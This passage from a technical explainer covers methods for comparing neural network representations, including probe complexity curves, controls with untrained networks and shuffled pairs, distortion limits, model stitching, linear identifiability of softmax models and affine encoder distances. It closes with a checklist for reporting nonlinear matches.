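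Pimentel and colleagues plot the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity, because neither end of the curve is usable alone. With the simplest probes, vectors that only identify the word beat those of BERT, a much stronger language model. With the most powerful probes, accuracy depends more on the information in the sentence than on how it is represented. The comparison also depends on the task. The curves showed no clear advantage for BERT on part-of-speech tagging, where a lookup table already gets 86% in English. On full sentence parsing in English, the area under the curve was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for word vectors that ignore context and 0.39 for random vectors.

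Which of two maps is more complex can depend on how complexity is measured. A rotation of 512 units has 130,816 free parameters, while the map that bends the circle into the loop has one if only the depth of the dent can vary. The bend is therefore simpler than the rotation by parameter count, but more complex by departure from linearity. Sutter and colleagues note that the probing literature never settled how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex probe. Their own curves were informative anyway, since simpler maps reached high accuracy as Pythia learned its task. In *Parasite Features*, they still recommend more expressive maps when simple ones fail, provided that researchers check whether the resulting pathway is real.

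### New inputs, untrained networks and shuffled pairs

A map that merely memorizes pairs of vectors should fail on new inputs, and the tripled circle shows this failure. Cubic maps fit the eight angles perfectly in both directions, because tripling a multiple of 45° twice returns the original angle. For a new input at 22.5°, which the second network places at 67.5°, the forward map is still correct, since the triple-angle formulas hold everywhere. The backward map also triples, so it sends 67.5° to 202.5°, directly opposite the correct point. No backward map can exist over the whole circle, because the second encoding maps different inputs to the same point.

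Held-out inputs can still contain elements that a map memorized in training. Hewitt and Liang's large probe reached 92.8% on random tags in unseen sentences because it had seen most of the words. The untrained Pythia model similarly passed until the test used names that the map had not seen in training. Holding out sentences, images or swaps at random may not prevent this, so researchers have to decide what the map could have memorized and hold that out. Even this wouldn't catch every false match, as the six-object task showed.

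An untrained network is a useful baseline because it usually keeps its inputs distinct but has learned nothing about the task. If a map fits the untrained network as well as it fits the trained one, we can't learn anything about training from the fit. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes this comparison to quantify how much a connecting map has learned on its own. An untrained network can score above zero because it preserves much of the structure of its inputs, so only the gap between the two scores is evidence of learned similarity.

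If we assign the second network's vectors to random inputs and refit the map, its score on the training pairs shows its capacity to memorize. Shuffling only within each class is a stricter test, of whether the map matches individual inputs or only classes. If it does equally well after this shuffle, it has matched only the classes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to probes that predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states early in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well by using only a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled ones in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and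 a perfect probe scores 1.

### A limit on stretching

Instead of limiting the formula, one can limit what the map does to distances. A map h has distortion at most K if, for every pair of vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖ / K ≤ ‖h(u) − h(v)‖ ≤ K ‖u − v‖.

With K = 1 the map preserves every distance, so it is an isometry. With any finite K, the map cannot merge distinct points or tear neighbours apart. It also cannot match x to the encoding x⁹, because x⁹ shrinks distances between numbers near 0 by arbitrarily large factors.

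For a finite sample, the smallest K that works is the largest ratio of a distance in the second network to the corresponding distance in the first, or the inverse of the smallest ratio, whichever is greater. In the table, neighbouring angles are the same distance apart on the line as on the circle.

| Encoding compared with the circle | Eight angles | Sixteen angles | All angles |
|---|---|---|---|
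| Rotated circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ellipse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bent loop | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.28 |
| Circle with each input at three times its angle | 2.41 | 4.26 | No finite K |
| Line from 0° to just short of 360° | 7 | 15 | No finite K |

On eight angles, a limit of K = 1 accepts only the rotated circle. K = 2 adds the ellipse, K = 2.2 the bent loop and K = 2.5 the tripled circle. At K = 7 the line also passes, although no continuous map takes the whole circle to it. As K grows further, every set of eight distinct points eventually passes, and the limit is then no more informative than allowing any homeomorphism.

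How K changes with sample size is more informative than its value at one size. For the line, the inputs on either side of the cut are neighbours on the circle but n − 1 steps apart on the line, so K = n − 1 for n angles. For the ellipse and the loop, K settles at a fixed value. A finite sample can't refute a homeomorphism, but a K that keeps rising as the inputs become denser is evidence against one.

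Limiting distortion to K has several drawbacks. The definition doesn't specify which K to use. Doubling all of one network's activations changes K, so researchers should first allow for an overall rescaling. Two maps with distortion K can combine into one with distortion K², so maps with a fixed K above 1 don't form a group, unlike the sets of maps on the ladder. As a result, network A can match B and B can match C while A fails to match C. K also depends on the worst pair of vectors, which are often so close together that noise can easily disturb them. A large K may reflect a real difference between representations, since a classifier that squeezes each class into a tight cluster will have a high distortion relative to its untrained version.

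### Maps that must work inside the second network

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher takes the early layers r of one trained network and the later layers of another, A, and freezes both. A small trainable map s, the stitching layer, connects them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

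min over s in S of loss(A_later ∘ s ∘ r) − loss(A),

where S is the set of allowed stitching layers. If the penalty is zero or negative, r serves A at least as well as A's own early layers.

The choice of S determines which transformations leave the stitching penalty unchanged. If S is a group, such as all rotations, then applying some g in S to r doesn't change the minimum, because the combinations s ∘ g make up the same set S. So if S is the permutations, the penalty is invariant to permutations. If S contained every invertible map, the vacuous equivalence would apply to stitching too. Most researchers use affine maps, and for image networks they apply the same affine map at every position in the image.

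In tests by Bansal and colleagues, replacing an image classifier's early layers with those of a classifier trained from a different random start raised error by at most 3 percentage points. For networks trained with and without labels, the increase was at most 5 points. CKA results for these pairs were inconsistent. Appending 1,000 random units to a layer also lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching layer can discard them. Stitching with an untrained network raised error substantially, especially in later layers, so the affine stitching layer alone did not explain the results for trained networks. Retraining all the later layers, by contrast, could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

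A low penalty is nevertheless weak evidence that two networks use the same information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey digits. When they stitched the two together and assigned each colour to one digit, the combined network classified the colour patches with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. They then replaced the first network with clouds of random vectors, one around a random centre for each class, and stitched these into a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was below 5% when the stitch came before the first or second block, 96.6% before the third and 100% before later blocks, compared with 76.1% for the intact classifier on photographs.

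Smith and colleagues think this works because the vectors form tight clusters. The stitching layer only has to send each cluster to a region where the later layers give the desired label. Accuracy fell when the researchers added noise that blurred the clusters. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a good map.

Part of the problem is how the stitching layer s is trained. Stitching usually trains s to get the correct labels, which is called task loss matching. Direct matching instead fits s so that its outputs are as close as possible to the second network's own activations. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested both on ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers. A sensible measure should rate each layer as most similar to itself, and should usually match it to the same layer in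 a copy trained from another seed. The table gives the share of layers for which this happened.

| Measure | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Copy, ResNet | Copy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching (remaining distance) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

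Balogh and Jelasity argue that task loss matching produces vectors that happen to trigger the right label but are unlike any that the second network normally processes. The alignment maps in the intervention tests were also free to produce such vectors. Direct matching removes much of this freedom, but it also penalizes differences that later layers ignore.

Another remedy is to check whether the networks treat the same inputs as alike. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, start from random noise and adjust it until the first network gives it almost the same vector as a real photograph. They train the stitching layer on such images, using the second network's response to each one as the target. If the second network also treats the adjusted images like the photographs, the stitching layer learns a map that works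 on real test images. Otherwise, it learns the wrong responses and fails the test.

In one comparison, Athanasiadis and colleagues used a classifier trained on images with a coloured pixel that gives away the class, and another trained on ordinary images. Ordinary stitching rated the two as highly similar in deep layers, but under the new test their similarity fell to chance. By the new test, networks trained to resist adversarial images (images altered to cause errors) also resemble each other more than ordinary networks do. The test is close to a check for merged inputs, but it counts near-merging too, so it catches many more differences. Athanasiadis and colleagues note that no independent standard for similarity exists to confirm their results, and they studied only image classifiers.

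Almudévar and Ortega show that two representations are functionally similar for a task only if a good stitching layer exists in each direction, so a low penalty in one direction isn't enough. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes a method that avoids training a stitching layer by replacing each vector with its angles to a fixed set of reference inputs. Rotating or rescaling a network's activations leaves these angles unchanged, so later layers trained on the angles from one network can accept those from another. This removes the risk that a stitching layer learns the task itself, but the method works only if the angles match across networks.

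### When equal outputs force a linear match

For some models, theory determines which differences to ignore. Most classifiers and language models end by giving each label y the score f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the last representation of the input and g(y) is a learned vector for the label. They then turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. That sum cancels in a ratio of two probabilities, so for any fixed label y₀,

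log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose two models of this kind, each with M units in the last representation, give the same probabilities for every input and label. The left side is then the same for both. Pick M labels for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ be the matrix for the same labels in the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = A f′(x) with A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ. The last representations differ only by a linear map, which is invertible if the vectors f(x) also span all M dimensions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* reviews this theorem and calls the requirement on labels and inputs the diversity condition.

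Comparing two such models doesn't require allowing for nonlinear transformations. If their last representations still differ after the best linear fit, their outputs must differ somewhere, so a measure that ignores the remaining nonlinear difference also ignores a difference in behaviour. However, the theorem requires at least M + 1 labels. A language model with 50,000 tokens has enough, but a ten-class image classifier with 512 final units doesn't. The theorem covers only the last representation, because the layers after an earlier one are nonlinear. It also assumes exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models never have.

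The same paper proves that two models can have almost identical output distributions while their representations are far from linearly related. For example, suppose there are four labels and two units. In the first model, g places labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° on a circle of radius ρ. The second model swaps the positions of labels 2 and 3. In both models, f sends each input to the point on the unit circle in the direction of its correct label. Both models then give the correct label the score ρ, but the lowest score goes to a different wrong label in each.

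| ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence between the models | Variance explained by the best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.124 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The KL divergence, a standard distance-like measure between probability distributions, weights each label by its probability. As ρ grows, the wrong labels become so improbable that disagreement over them barely affects the divergence, while the representations don't change. Two models can therefore both have near-perfect training loss even though no linear map relates their representations. The paper reports dissimilar representations in image classifiers with similarly good performance, apparently for this reason.

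The paper also constructs a distance between distributions that guarantees similar representations when it is small. This distance compares the logarithms of the probabilities, each divided by how much it varies, and takes the worst label or input instead of an average. In the example, the disagreement over wrong labels and the variation both grow in proportion to ρ, so this distance doesn't shrink. If it is at most ε, the paper's measure of representational dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the layer's width, so the guarantee is weaker for wide layers. On synthetic data, however, wider networks had closer distributions and more similar representations.

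Chan, Boumasmoud and colleagues (2024), in *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders*, drop the requirement that the models have similar outputs and ask what an affine match guarantees for future tasks. Their distance from an encoder h to an encoder g is

d(h, g) = the smallest possible value, over invertible affine maps ψ, of the largest error ‖h(y) − ψ(g(y))‖ over all texts y.

Only g may be transformed. If the definition allowed both encoders to be transformed, shrinking them towards a point would make every distance 0.

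This distance is asymmetric, as the adding networks show. Invertible affine maps can approximate arbitrarily closely the singular map that turns the torus into the disc, so d(disc, torus) is 0. In the other direction, the disc merges (a, b) with (b, a), which can lie 2.83 apart on the torus. Any map from the disc sends the merged vector to a single point, so when the two pairs are that far apart, its error on one of them is at least 1.41. Chan and colleagues use this asymmetry to order encoders by whether one can reproduce another, and they prove that an encoder can't reproduce one whose vectors span more dimensions.

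Their main guarantee is about classifiers that apply an affine map to the encoder's vectors and then convert the scores to probabilities. If d(h, g) is small, then for every such classifier on h there is one on g with nearly the same outputs, although the possible gap grows with the size of the classifier's weights. Their definition also allows continuous maps or small neural networks in place of ψ, but the guarantee then fails because its proof requires that ψ followed by an affine map still be affine. In their experiments on pretrained encoders, affine distance correlated positively with differences in performance on later tasks. They used ordinary linear fits on finite samples because the largest error over all texts is too hard to minimize.

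### Reporting a nonlinear match

Researchers who report a nonlinear match can make it possible to judge by following these steps.

1. Name the inputs, the layers and the pairing, and report any inputs that one network merges and the other doesn't.
2. Fit an affine map first. If the match concerns the last representations of two models that meet the diversity condition, explain why an affine map isn't enough, and compare log-probabilities for unlikely labels as well as likely ones.
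3. Fit increasingly flexible maps and plot accuracy against complexity, naming the measure of complexity.
4. Fit in both directions, and test on inputs that lack whatever the map could have memorized, such as particular names or objects.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with an untrained network and with pairs shuffled within classes, and plot those curves alongside the first.
6. Report the smallest K after rescaling, for at least two sample sizes.
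7. Pass the translated vectors through the second network's later layers. Compare the results with that network's own outputs, including its errors, and check that the vectors resemble those it normally produces.
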